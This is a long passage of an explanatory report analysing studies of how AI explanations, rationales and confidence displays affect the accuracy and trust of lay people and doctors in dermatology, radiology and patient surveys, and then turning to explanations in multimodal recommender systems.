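Doctors do not always resist a model's wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. The figure was 92% with no supporting source and 35% when the physician judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer. Physicians who were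 already persuaded may have judged the sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole drop. Even so, the result suggests that medical training alone is not enough protection.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether a rationale helps lay people on average depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of right outputs. With the changes that Xu and colleagues measured, the average effect on accuracy, in percentage points, is

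written rationale: 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) = 34.5p − 21.1

bare prediction: 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p) = 23.2p − 14.6.

In the experiment, p was 10 ÷ 12, or 0.833. The formulas then give gains of 7.7 and 4.7 points, which match the observed 7.7 and 4.8 apart from rounding. The rationale does better than the bare prediction when

34.5p − 21.1 > 23.2p − 14.6,

which simplifies to 11.3p > 6.5, or p above about 0.58.

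| Share of AI outputs that are right | Effect of written rationale | Effect of bare prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 83.3% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |

The AI has to be right about 63% of the time before its predictions alone improve on people's own judgment, and about 61% of the time if it also gives a rationale. When it is right 60% of the time, people do better with the rationale than with the prediction alone, but they would do best without the AI.

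These figures hold only if the effects of right and wrong outputs stay the same as p changes, and those effects may change. People who notice frequent mistakes might stop following the AI, which would reduce both effects. A more accurate AI would also make its remaining mistakes on different moles, perhaps ones that people find difficult even without it, so following its wrong outputs would do less harm.

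The threshold of 0.58 is also imprecise, because neither of the differences used to calculate it was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the extra harm from rationales when the AI was wrong extends to 13.7 points. If the harm were that large and the extra benefit were still 4.8 points, the threshold would be 13.7 ÷ (13.7 + 4.8), or 0.74.

### What an average hides

The formula counts every mistake equally, although a missed melanoma is far worse than a false alarm. An AI can also be accurate overall and still fail on the dangerous cases. The meta-analysis *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a test in India of Aysa, a consumer skin app. Across 12 groups of skin disease, its top three suggestions included the right one in 86.1% of cases (its sensitivity). For malignant tumours, its top sensitivity was 10%.

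Suppose 1,000 people each photograph a mole, and ten of the moles are melanomas. An invented app is right about 90% of the harmless moles and 10% of the melanomas, so it is right 89.2% of the time overall. If the effects from the mole experiment apply equally to both kinds of mole, the number of right decisions changes as follows, compared with no AI:

| | 990 harmless moles | 10 melanomas | All 1,000 |
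|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | +98.5 | −1.8 | +96.7 |
| Bare prediction | +62.2 | −1.2 | +60.9 |

The app would leave people with melanoma worse off, and adding the rationale would harm them further, even though both improve overall accuracy. Compared with the bare prediction, the rationale prevents about 36 false alarms per 1,000 people but causes 0.54 more missed melanomas, or one for every 68 false alarms prevented. It is an improvement only if a missed melanoma is less than 68 times as bad as a false alarm, which few patients would accept.

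For a woman who has a melanoma, the relevant p is the share of melanomas that the AI recognises. If that share is below 0.58, by this arithmetic a rationale makes her less likely to decide correctly than a bare prediction does, however accurate the app is on other people's moles. Developers should therefore report separately how rationales affect decisions about melanomas. Xu and colleagues reported melanoma results separately for AI help as a whole, and found the 0.5-point change that could have been chance.

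### Naming a condition and deciding what to do

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if she then takes the right step. Google Research tested both the diagnosis and the next step in a trial that *JAMA Dermatology* published in April 2026. The 2,345 US participants had all looked for information about a skin problem in the past year. Each considered five cases and imagined having the condition. The photographs in these cases came from 127 patients of a remote dermatology service (Lutton, 2026, *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*).

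One group used ordinary tools such as web search. A second used a prototype that displayed three to seven possible conditions, with textbook pictures and general information about symptoms and treatment. A third saw the same display, but a panel of dermatologists chose the conditions to simulate a perfect AI. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) gives the exact results. The third row below is the first row minus the second.

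| | Ordinary tools | AI tool | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Named the right one | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Named a wrong one | 33.3% | 39.5% | 25.6% |
| Chose the right next step | 60% | No significant improvement | 63% |

The AI tool nearly tripled the share of correct names, but it also raised the share of wrong ones by about six percentage points because more people were willing to guess. Those who guessed wrong may have seen a doctor, or decided not to, with a mistaken idea they would not otherwise have had.

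In the third group, the results depended heavily on the display and the user. People named the right condition in only 36.2% of cases, even though the dermatologists' list matched the reference diagnosis. Most had trouble picking the condition out from the alternatives or preferred not to guess.

People with the AI tool were no better at choosing what to do, and they chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have in 30% of cases, compared with 27% in the control group. Google Research suspects that the information was too general. It described each condition without accounting for its severity in the photograph. For example, a patient who correctly identifies eczema still doesn't know whether to use a cream or go to a clinic.

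The trial has limits that could have skewed its results in either direction. The participants did not have the conditions they were asked about, so they couldn't feel an itch or remember when a spot appeared, and they may have taken less care. The analysis also did not account for skin tone. The tool displayed possible conditions without explaining why the AI had chosen them, so the trial can't show whether explaining the AI's suggestions for each photograph would have improved people's next steps.

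### Trust and the decision to see a doctor

Trust affects what people say they would do. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, asked 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel to imagine using a mole app. Each person saw a high-risk and a low-risk result from the AI alone, and the same two results after a dermatologist had checked them remotely. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 66 for the AI alone to 77 with the dermatologist. People also became more willing to follow the advice, and the rise in trust statistically accounted for all of that increase.

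Half the participants in the trial were asked to imagine that they were worried about the mole, and the other half that they were only curious. After a high-risk result from the AI alone, 7.3% of the worried group and 12.0% of the curious group would not have made a prompt appointment. When a dermatologist had also checked the result, the figures were 4.8% and 6.8%. A short statement that a dermatologist had checked the result therefore made people more willing to act on a warning, even though it gave no reasons for the result.

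After a low-risk result from the AI alone, 35.8% of the worried group would still have made an appointment within a week. Swain and colleagues classify this as neglecting the advice, since needless visits fill up clinics. But if the app had missed a melanoma, the appointment would have protected these people. The imaginary moles had no true diagnosis, so the trial can measure trust and intended reliance but not overreliance.

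Real users may be more cautious than participants in experiments. Swain and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch study of a skin app in which detection of malignant and premalignant lesions rose by 32%, while insurance claims for benign ones tripled or quadrupled. Even people with low-risk results had twice as many claims for benign lesions, so they didn't simply accept the app's reassurance. However, the figures don't show how a persuasive rationale would have affected them.

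### Judging first

Researchers have proposed many remedies for overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides them into those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand how reliable the system is. A simple example of the first kind is making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zewe reports that this might work better than giving people more detailed explanations.

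Xu and colleagues asked some lay people to judge a mole before seeing the AI's output and showed others the output first. Once everyone had seen both, those who had judged first were no more accurate (p = 0.650). Seeing the AI's output first raised the share of participants who deferred to it by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant for any display.

For doctors, final accuracy was also the same in both orders. Deference increased most with written rationales, by 19 points. The 153 doctors were spread over eight combinations of display and order, so each group had only about 19 doctors and the increase amounts to roughly four of them. According to the study's summary, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and doctors when the AI was wrong. The tests of deference don't fully support that claim for lay people.

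Making a judgment before seeing the AI's result can only help people who know what to look for. Participants in the experiment had just learned the warning signs, but most people who open an app have not. An app could ask users about each sign, and about any recent change, before it shows a result, so that their answers would be on record if the AI disagreed with them. This design still needs to be tested in a trial.

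### Showing uncertainty

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, lead author Orson Xu says a good health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. A confidence score may not be enough to do this. In his experiment, people who saw only a prediction and a confidence score still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

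An experiment cited by Palod and colleagues helps explain this. Confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If an app gives each of ten moles a well-calibrated score of 80%, about two of the outputs are wrong, and the user can't tell from the scores which ones. A score can still be useful if the app ties it to an action, such as seeing a doctor whenever the score for "harmless" falls below a certain level. The experiments described here did not test such a rule.

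General warnings about AI are easier to add. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others read cards about the risks of language models, either in general or for health questions, and with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. All participants then viewed example conversations about topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

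The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate amount, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Confidence was higher with the cards among participants who knew more about AI, and lower among those less inclined to think analytically.

Lower confidence may be appropriate. In the group without cards, the people who understood language models least were the most confident about when to rely on them, so some of that confidence was probably misplaced. But Zhou and colleagues measured only how people felt. Because a general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, it could make someone distrust both and ignore the AI when it correctly flags a melanoma.

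### Showing similar cases

Xu and colleagues recommend similar images for lay people because comparing pictures takes active effort, whereas a reader can accept text passively. Their results offer little support for this recommendation. Similar images had a smaller effect than written rationales both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but neither difference was significant. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar images still lost 17.0 points of accuracy.

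One reason may be that the display only included images with the predicted diagnosis, so it gave people no grounds to doubt a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues did not give lay people the alternative described earlier, which shows the closest images whatever their diagnosis.

The closest evidence on lay people is a smaller study, described by Google Research, in which 110 people with real skin problems used an app and then spoke to a clinician. They relied heavily on matching their skin to the textbook pictures. The app more than tripled the share who could name their condition, although that share remained low. Clinicians found the app helpful in 92% of the consultations, partly because they and the patients could look at the same pictures. Matching by eye seems to come naturally to patients, but they have trouble choosing the right match, as did the group with the dermatologists' list.

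### Showing the evidence against

A rationale can also include reasons against the answer it accompanies. For a mole that the app labels harmless, it might mention both the even colour and a border that is uneven on one side. Palod and colleagues tested such explanations on lay people, but with exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They chose high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about the problems but would usually be unable to solve them. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the AI had answered correctly, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which ones.

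The study had about 25 people in each group. The rates at which they accepted wrong answers follow from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full step-by-step reasoning | 76% | 55% |
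| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Two-sided arguments made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good explanation should. People who saw the model's full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly overall (60.4%) as those who saw two-sided arguments, so Palod and colleagues go too far in saying that no other format really improved people's ability to tell right from wrong. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 58% and 47% could easily be chance.

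Two-sided arguments have a cost as well. Compared with one-sided ones, they reduced acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and of wrong answers by 11.5 points. If those effects stayed fixed, people would make more correct judgments with two-sided arguments only when

11.5(1 − p) > 7.3p,

or p is below about 0.61. With an AI that is right 83% of the time, as in the mole experiment, two-sided arguments would lower people's average accuracy by about four points.

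A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore reject two-sided explanations for a good AI, but average accuracy doesn't show which kinds of mistakes people make. When the app says "harmless", evidence against that result may lead the woman to see a doctor. The appointment is unnecessary if the app was right, but the doctor may find a melanoma if it was wrong. When the app says "melanoma", doubt is more dangerous because it could persuade her to stay at home. An app could therefore show evidence against a reassuring result but not against a warning. Palod and colleagues did not use moles, and Xu and colleagues did not use two-sided text, so a trial of this idea would need to combine the two designs and count missed melanomas separately from false alarms.

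## Explanations that reach the patient through a doctor

So far, the woman with the mole has read the app's explanations on her own. In hospitals, an AI system's output usually goes to a doctor, who interprets it and explains the diagnosis to the patient. The doctor's medical training may help catch the AI's mistakes, but the doctor's own explanation can also fail. The AI's explanation may persuade the doctor of a wrong diagnosis. The doctor may then repeat a false reason to the patient, leave out the AI's part in the diagnosis, or lose the patient's trust by mentioning it.

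### Three kinds of output for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each typed in diagnoses for 20 real cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a description of about 55 words and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which was prompted to give one group a diagnosis, another the five most likely diagnoses with explanations, and the third a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

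| Output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 0.150 |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 2.5 | 0.446 |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 | 0.001 |

Radiologists given the step-by-step rationale were also more accurate than those given the short answer, by 7.2 points (p = 0.040), and those given the list, by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). But the AI alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

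Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists' answers matched the AI's give only partial support:

| AI's output | Short answer | List (first diagnosis) | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
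| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown the step-by-step rationale resisted wrong diagnoses far better than those shown the list, but no better than those shown the short answer, so the list was the dangerous format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. For one patient with melanoma of the eye that had spread, the step-by-step rationale included this diagnosis, while the list began with "metastatic carcinoma" and omitted melanoma.

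The second row of the table shows that when the diagnosis was right but the rationale contained an error, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 94% of the time. Their accuracy didn't suffer, but a doctor who accepts a right diagnosis along with a false reason may repeat that reason to the patient.

Part of the rationale's advantage probably came from better answers rather than from the format. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with the step-by-step prompt and 15 with the plain prompt. When GPT-4 was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis about 90% of the time, so one extra right answer in 20 could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. The real effect was probably smaller, because some radiologists would have solved the extra case anyway.

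Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still scored higher with the rationale than with the short answer (p = 0.016). They also looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the rationale, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI, and the rationale had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases where AI help made the most difference, so it can't rule out a benefit from the format.

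Another adjustment, for decision time and text length, reduced the rationale's lead over the short answer to 2.5 points. This adjustment may be too strict, since a rationale could help by making doctors spend longer on a case.

It's also doubtful that the radiologists saw the reasoning that produced the diagnosis. In Spitzer and colleagues' printed example, the "step-by-step" output gives the diagnosis in its first sentence and the reasons afterwards. The output is therefore a self-account in the sense used earlier, and its reasons could not have shaped the diagnosis.

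### Why rationales helped some doctors more than others

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, written rationales produced the smallest gain of any display for primary care doctors. Some of the conflict with the radiologists' results may be due to chance, since the primary care doctors' difference was not significant and the radiologists' advantage over the short answer was barely significant.

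The two groups also differed in how well they could check what they read. Without AI, the primary care doctors rarely named the right disease, whereas the radiologists were right 77.6% of the time on the restricted set of cases above. A doctor who can nearly solve a case may need only a reminder of an overlooked finding, but one who has no idea what the disease is can't judge whether the listed signs are the important ones.

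Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects across levels of experience, although the most experienced specialists should benefit most if the benefit came mainly from the ability to check. But all the participants were radiologists, so the range of experience was too narrow to predict how doctors outside the specialty would do.

The experiments also differed in how they produced the AI's text. Xu and colleagues kept the AI's answers the same in every display, whereas in the radiology experiment one model wrote both the diagnosis and the reasons, so changing the prompt could change both. Xu and colleagues therefore isolated the effect of format better, but their task was so hard for the doctors that the results may have little bearing on specialists. To separate these causes, researchers could give radiologists and primary care doctors identical diagnoses with and without a rationale.

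Earlier work on chest X-rays also found that format matters, and that doctors often follow wrong advice whatever the format. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice with either a marked region of the X-ray or similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked region and 85.3% with the similar images. When the advice was wrong, these figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The marked region also led physicians to spend less time considering the advice, which is efficient only if the advice is right.

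The wider literature is just as mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies of whether explanations improve clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count doesn't account for the size or quality of the studies, but it makes it hard to defend any general claim that explanations help doctors.

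### Where dermatologists look

Most of these experiments don't show whether the doctors read the explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tracked dermatologists' eyes as they judged magnified images of moles. The study used an improved version of the system described earlier, which links each sign of melanoma to a region of the image. The new version displayed only the explanation with the highest confidence.

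Each of the 76 dermatologists judged 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone, and later judged the same images with explanations added. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or about one more mole judged correctly in every 36. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. As with the radiologists, more experienced doctors did not benefit more.

The explanations always came in the second round, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, because physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But a second look could still help a dermatologist who doesn't remember the first one. A group that judged the images twice without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look. In the 25 sessions with a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam,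 the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

The eye tracker counted fixations, which are pauses of the gaze that lasted about a third of a second on average:

| Average fixations per image | Dermatologist agreed with AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis with explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked around more when they disagreed with the AI, an encouraging sign that they didn't just dismiss or accept its answer, though difficult moles may also cause both disagreement and longer inspection. Disagreement went with 5.4 extra fixations without an explanation and 6.0 with one, so explanations changed this pattern little. When the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rounds. As in the radiology experiment, explanations went with better accuracy, but without clear evidence that they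 helped doctors catch errors.

### What clinicians say they value

Developers often ask clinicians which explanations they like. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians factor weights, counterfactuals and if-then rules as explanations for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The clinicians rated, from −2 to 2, how much they agreed that each explanation raised their trust in the prediction. Factor weights averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Factor weights also scored highest on how well clinicians felt they understood the model and the explanation.

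Of the 39 participants, 30 preferred to see only the few most important factors, and nearly half wanted several formats together. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suspect that nurses follow set procedures more often, so explanations are less likely to affect what they do next.

These ratings have the same weakness as patients' ratings of their own understanding, because Brown and colleagues did not test whether clinicians had read the explanations correctly. They measured each explanation's influence by having clinicians rank the five most important signs before and after seeing it. Factor weights changed the rankings most. But an expert had confirmed that all five invented patients looked high-risk, so every alarm was plausible, and the study can't show which format would help a nurse recognise a false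 alarm.

The explanation doctors trust most may not be the best one for exposing errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about AI that grades how far a cancer has spread. They most trusted the explanation that best matched their own clinical reasoning. Another display, which let them verify individual lesions, raised their confidence when it agreed with what they saw and lowered it when it exposed a mistake. An explanation that can raise or lower a doctor's trust is more useful than one that can only raise it. Spitzer and colleagues likewise found that radiologists considered the three outputs about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed.

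Reviews that count how often explanations increase trust can therefore mislead. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), four of seven medical imaging studies found that explanations raised clinicians' trust. Whether this increase was good depends on how often the systems were right. In the review of AI-assisted decisions, some of the drops in trust occurred when a system explained incorrect advice, which is when trust should fall.

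### What patients think of a doctor who uses AI

After a doctor recommends something, the patient decides whether to follow the recommendation. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 US adults in summer 2024. Each considered six imaginary situations, such as having a lung biopsy after a suspicious X-ray or getting a psychiatric evaluation. The recommendation came from a doctor alone in two situations, from a doctor with a risk calculator in two, and from a doctor with AI in two.

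People trusted the doctor who used AI less than the doctor who used a risk calculator (odds ratio 0.59). The odds ratio for intending to follow the recommendation was 0.84. Odds ratios can make differences sound larger than they are. The percentages below exclude people who were neutral or undecided. They come from the survey's statistical model for its baseline group, white male baby boomers considering treatment for a relative with sepsis.

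| Who recommends the treatment | Trusted the recommendation | Likely to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 90% | 87% |
| Doctor with risk calculator | 86% | 89% |
| Doctor with AI | 79% | 87% |

AI noticeably lowered trust but, compared with a doctor alone, hardly changed what people said they would do. The recommendation mattered much more. In the heart failure scenario, where the doctor advised going home from the emergency room, the odds of following the advice were about a quarter of those in the sepsis scenario.

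When Rossi and colleagues asked which approach people preferred, the doctor with a risk calculator came first in every situation except depression, where the doctor alone came first by a narrow margin. Only 18% to 21% preferred the doctor with AI. These results are weak evidence that patients want tools that explain themselves, because the survey's definitions pushed people towards that answer. The definitions stated that risk calculators "can easily explain how they get to the risk prediction" and that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used", but did not mention that AI might be more accurate.

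Nobody in the survey saw an explanation from either tool, so the results show how people respond to a description. The description also makes risk calculators sound better than they are, since most members of the public misread the explanations of one such calculator, QCancer.

Few people seemed to worry mainly about missing explanations. When Rossi and colleagues asked about concerns with AI, roughly 2% of answers were mainly about transparency, 8.5% were about errors, and 31% reported no concern. The researchers gave each answer only one label, so some people who raised another concern may also have cared about transparency.

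A doctor's backing doesn't reassure everyone. One participant thought doctors do what drug companies want, and people who had experienced more discrimination in medical settings trusted recommendations less across all three sources. When an explanation reaches these patients through a doctor, their distrust of the doctor adds to their distrust of the AI.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

A doctor who mentions AI also has to decide what to say if the AI disagrees. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State-led experiment in which 135 US adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. The assistant either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

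Agreement made Dr. Alex's recommendation more credible. Disagreement made people see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor was lazier. However, Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a human doctor, and both effects appeared only among people who found it human-like. A brief session about everyday stress may also be a poor predictor of how a cancer patient would react.

A patient can reasonably feel less certain when a doctor and an AI disagree, because the disagreement is evidence that the doctor may be wrong. Suppose each chooses correctly between two treatments 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time. When they disagree, the doctor is right only half the time.

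The researchers' advice on wording is therefore open to criticism. Cheng Chen, the first author, suggests a doctor could say that one of the tools has highlighted some points to explore together. That would protect the patient's trust, but she wouldn't learn that the AI had recommended something else. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them when they use AI in their care. People who want to know that AI was used would probably also want to know when its recommendation differed from their doctor's.

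Co-author S. Shyam Sundar recommends explaining why the AI might disagree with the doctor, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is not Western. This is more useful to the patient, provided it is true, but a doctor who doesn't know what data the AI learned from would only be offering a plausible guess. Many doctors may not know. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 89% of healthcare providers had used AI in the past year but only 20% had received formal training on it.

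### What oversight is worth

Patients seem to count on doctors to correct AI. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Doctors underestimate this openness. According to Yesil, 36% of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable, about 20 points below the poll's figure.

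Other polls look less favourable. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) describes the same Pew research and reports that 47% expected AI to worsen patient-doctor relationships, while 10% expected it to improve them. In an Ohio State poll of 1,007 adults, covered in CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

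The Gallup and Pew results are compatible, because people can accept a clinician who can overrule the AI, as Gallup described, and still dislike one who relies on it, as Pew described. In practice, though, both descriptions may fit the same doctor, who has full power to overrule the AI but is little inclined to do so.

A doctor's power to override an AI helps the patient only if the doctor recognises when the output is wrong. In the radiology experiment, doctors rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses that came with a step-by-step rationale, but at most 37% when the wrong diagnosis came first in a list. A hospital can truthfully promise human review with either format, but that review protects patients much less when the AI gives a list.

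Relying on AI may also weaken the skills doctors need to review its output. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI in their work, and 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Doctors currently use AI mostly for documentation and summaries, so these figures don't show that they already defer to it on diagnoses. Concern was stronger among doctors with less than ten years in practice, who have probably had fewer chances to build those skills without AI.

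### Whether a doctor who deferred can explain

Suppose the woman sees a dermatologist who at first considers her mole harmless. The clinic's AI labels it "melanoma" and mentions an irregular border, and the dermatologist accepts the result. When she asks why he suspects cancer, he says the border is irregular.

Much of what a dermatologist can tell his patient doesn't depend on how he reached the diagnosis. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, the article on the MediBot experiments, notes that physicians sometimes explain how a disease works and sometimes justify a particular diagnosis from the evidence. A dermatologist who deferred to the AI can still explain melanoma and what a biopsy involves. His justification of the diagnosis is harder to assess. If he started from the AI's answer and looked for signs to support it, he did much the same as the second model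 in the mole experiment, which wrote reasons for the classifier's answers.

But unlike that model, the doctor can examine the mole again, ask whether it has changed or bled, compare it with the patient's other moles, and reject the AI's answer if the evidence is poor. If he makes these checks, the explanation becomes his own, even though the AI suggested it. The test is whether he would have dropped the diagnosis if the border had turned out to be smooth, and researchers test a model's explanations the same way.

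If he would have accepted the diagnosis anyway, the woman gets a false sense of a second opinion. In the earlier calculation, agreement between an independent doctor and AI meant that they were right 94% of the time. The figure drops as the doctor copies the AI's answer more often:

| Share of cases in which the doctor copies the AI | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
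| Half | 86% |
| All | 80% |

A doctor who always copies the AI doesn't improve on its 80% accuracy, but the patient hears that the doctor and the AI agree. She can't tell from the explanation whether the doctor reached the same conclusion independently, because a doctor can describe the border equally well either way. EU law makes this worse, because its right to an explanation of automated decisions largely stops applying once a doctor makes the final decision.

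Recording the doctor's opinion before showing the AI's would preserve an independent view, but it is unclear whether this reduces accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped most when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses, and helped little afterwards. But in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the order made no difference to the doctors' accuracy. Hospitals could test both orders on their own cases before choosing one.

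The woman can also ask the dermatologist what he thought before he saw the AI's result. An honest answer would be that he had considered the mole harmless, and found the border more irregular only after the AI's result contradicted that. This disagreement is a good reason for a biopsy, and knowing about it would help her understand her situation better than a confident description of the border.

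## Shopping recommendations and image descriptions for blind people

A dermatologist who doubts an AI's answer can examine the mole again. A shopper who doubts a recommendation can usually buy the product, try it and return it, so most mistakes do little harm. But a blind person who asks a vision-and-language model to read a medicine label can't check the answer against the label, and a wrong dose could seriously harm her.

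### How a multimodal recommender works

A recommender system ranks products for a particular customer. Older systems relied mainly on customer behaviour. If people who bought the same boots as this customer also bought a certain rain jacket, the system suggested the jacket. This method fails for a new jacket that nobody has bought. Multimodal recommenders address this problem by using product photos and text, as Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation*.

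One encoder turns the jacket's photo into a vector, and another does the same for its description and reviews. The system also keeps a vector for the customer, learned from what he has viewed and bought, and measures how well the vectors match. In the design that is easiest to explain, each source of information gets its own score, and the system adds them up:

score = w₁ × photo match + w₂ × text match + w₃ × behaviour match

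Suppose the matches are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The jacket then scores 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.69. The photo accounts for about two thirds of that score, and the system can truthfully report this share. Other recommenders merge the vectors before they calculate a score. This lets the photo and text affect each other, but the system then needs a method such as SHAP to report separate shares.

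Even a correct share doesn't tell the customer what it was about the photo that mattered. Recommenders commonly add one of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What the customer might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image region | The photo with the hood lit up | Whether the hood's shape, colour or fabric mattered |
| Matched attributes | "Dark green with a hood, like others you viewed" | Whether the ranking used these attributes |
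| Review-based text | "Keeps you dry on long walks" | Whether this had any part in the ranking |
| "People like you" | "Customers who bought your boots also bought this" | Whether the jacket suits this customer |

Some designs tie the explanation more closely to the ranking. Liang and colleagues' model splits the vector for a clothing photo into separate factors, such as colour and neckline, and trains a classifier on each so that the factor keeps its meaning. If the ranking uses those factors, a list of matched attributes can faithfully explain it. Another model uses customers' reviews to determine which regions of a photo get the most attention.

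Developers rarely check such explanations with customers. Liang and colleagues list the measures used to evaluate 29 methods that build explanation into the recommender, and name human evaluation for only one. Most of the other measures capture how well the system predicts choices, or how many words its explanation shares with a reference text. An explanation that reads like a real review scores well on shared words, so this measure tests plausibility. *Effects of Argumentative Explanation Types on the Perception of Review-Based Recommendations*, by Hernandez-Bocanegra, Donkers and Ziegler, suggests that review-based text can make a recommender seem more transparent to users. Such text could do so without revealing anything about the ranking.

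### Seven aims and a test of good choices

Whether an explanation is good depends on what it is for. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) distinguishes seven aims an explanation can have. The examples here are invented.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example for the rain jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "We matched this to the colours you view most" |
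| Scrutability | Let the user correct the system | "Was the child's coat a gift? Leave it out" |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | "Eight in ten customers keep what we suggest" |
| Effectiveness | Help the user decide well | "Fully waterproof, but the sleeves are short" |
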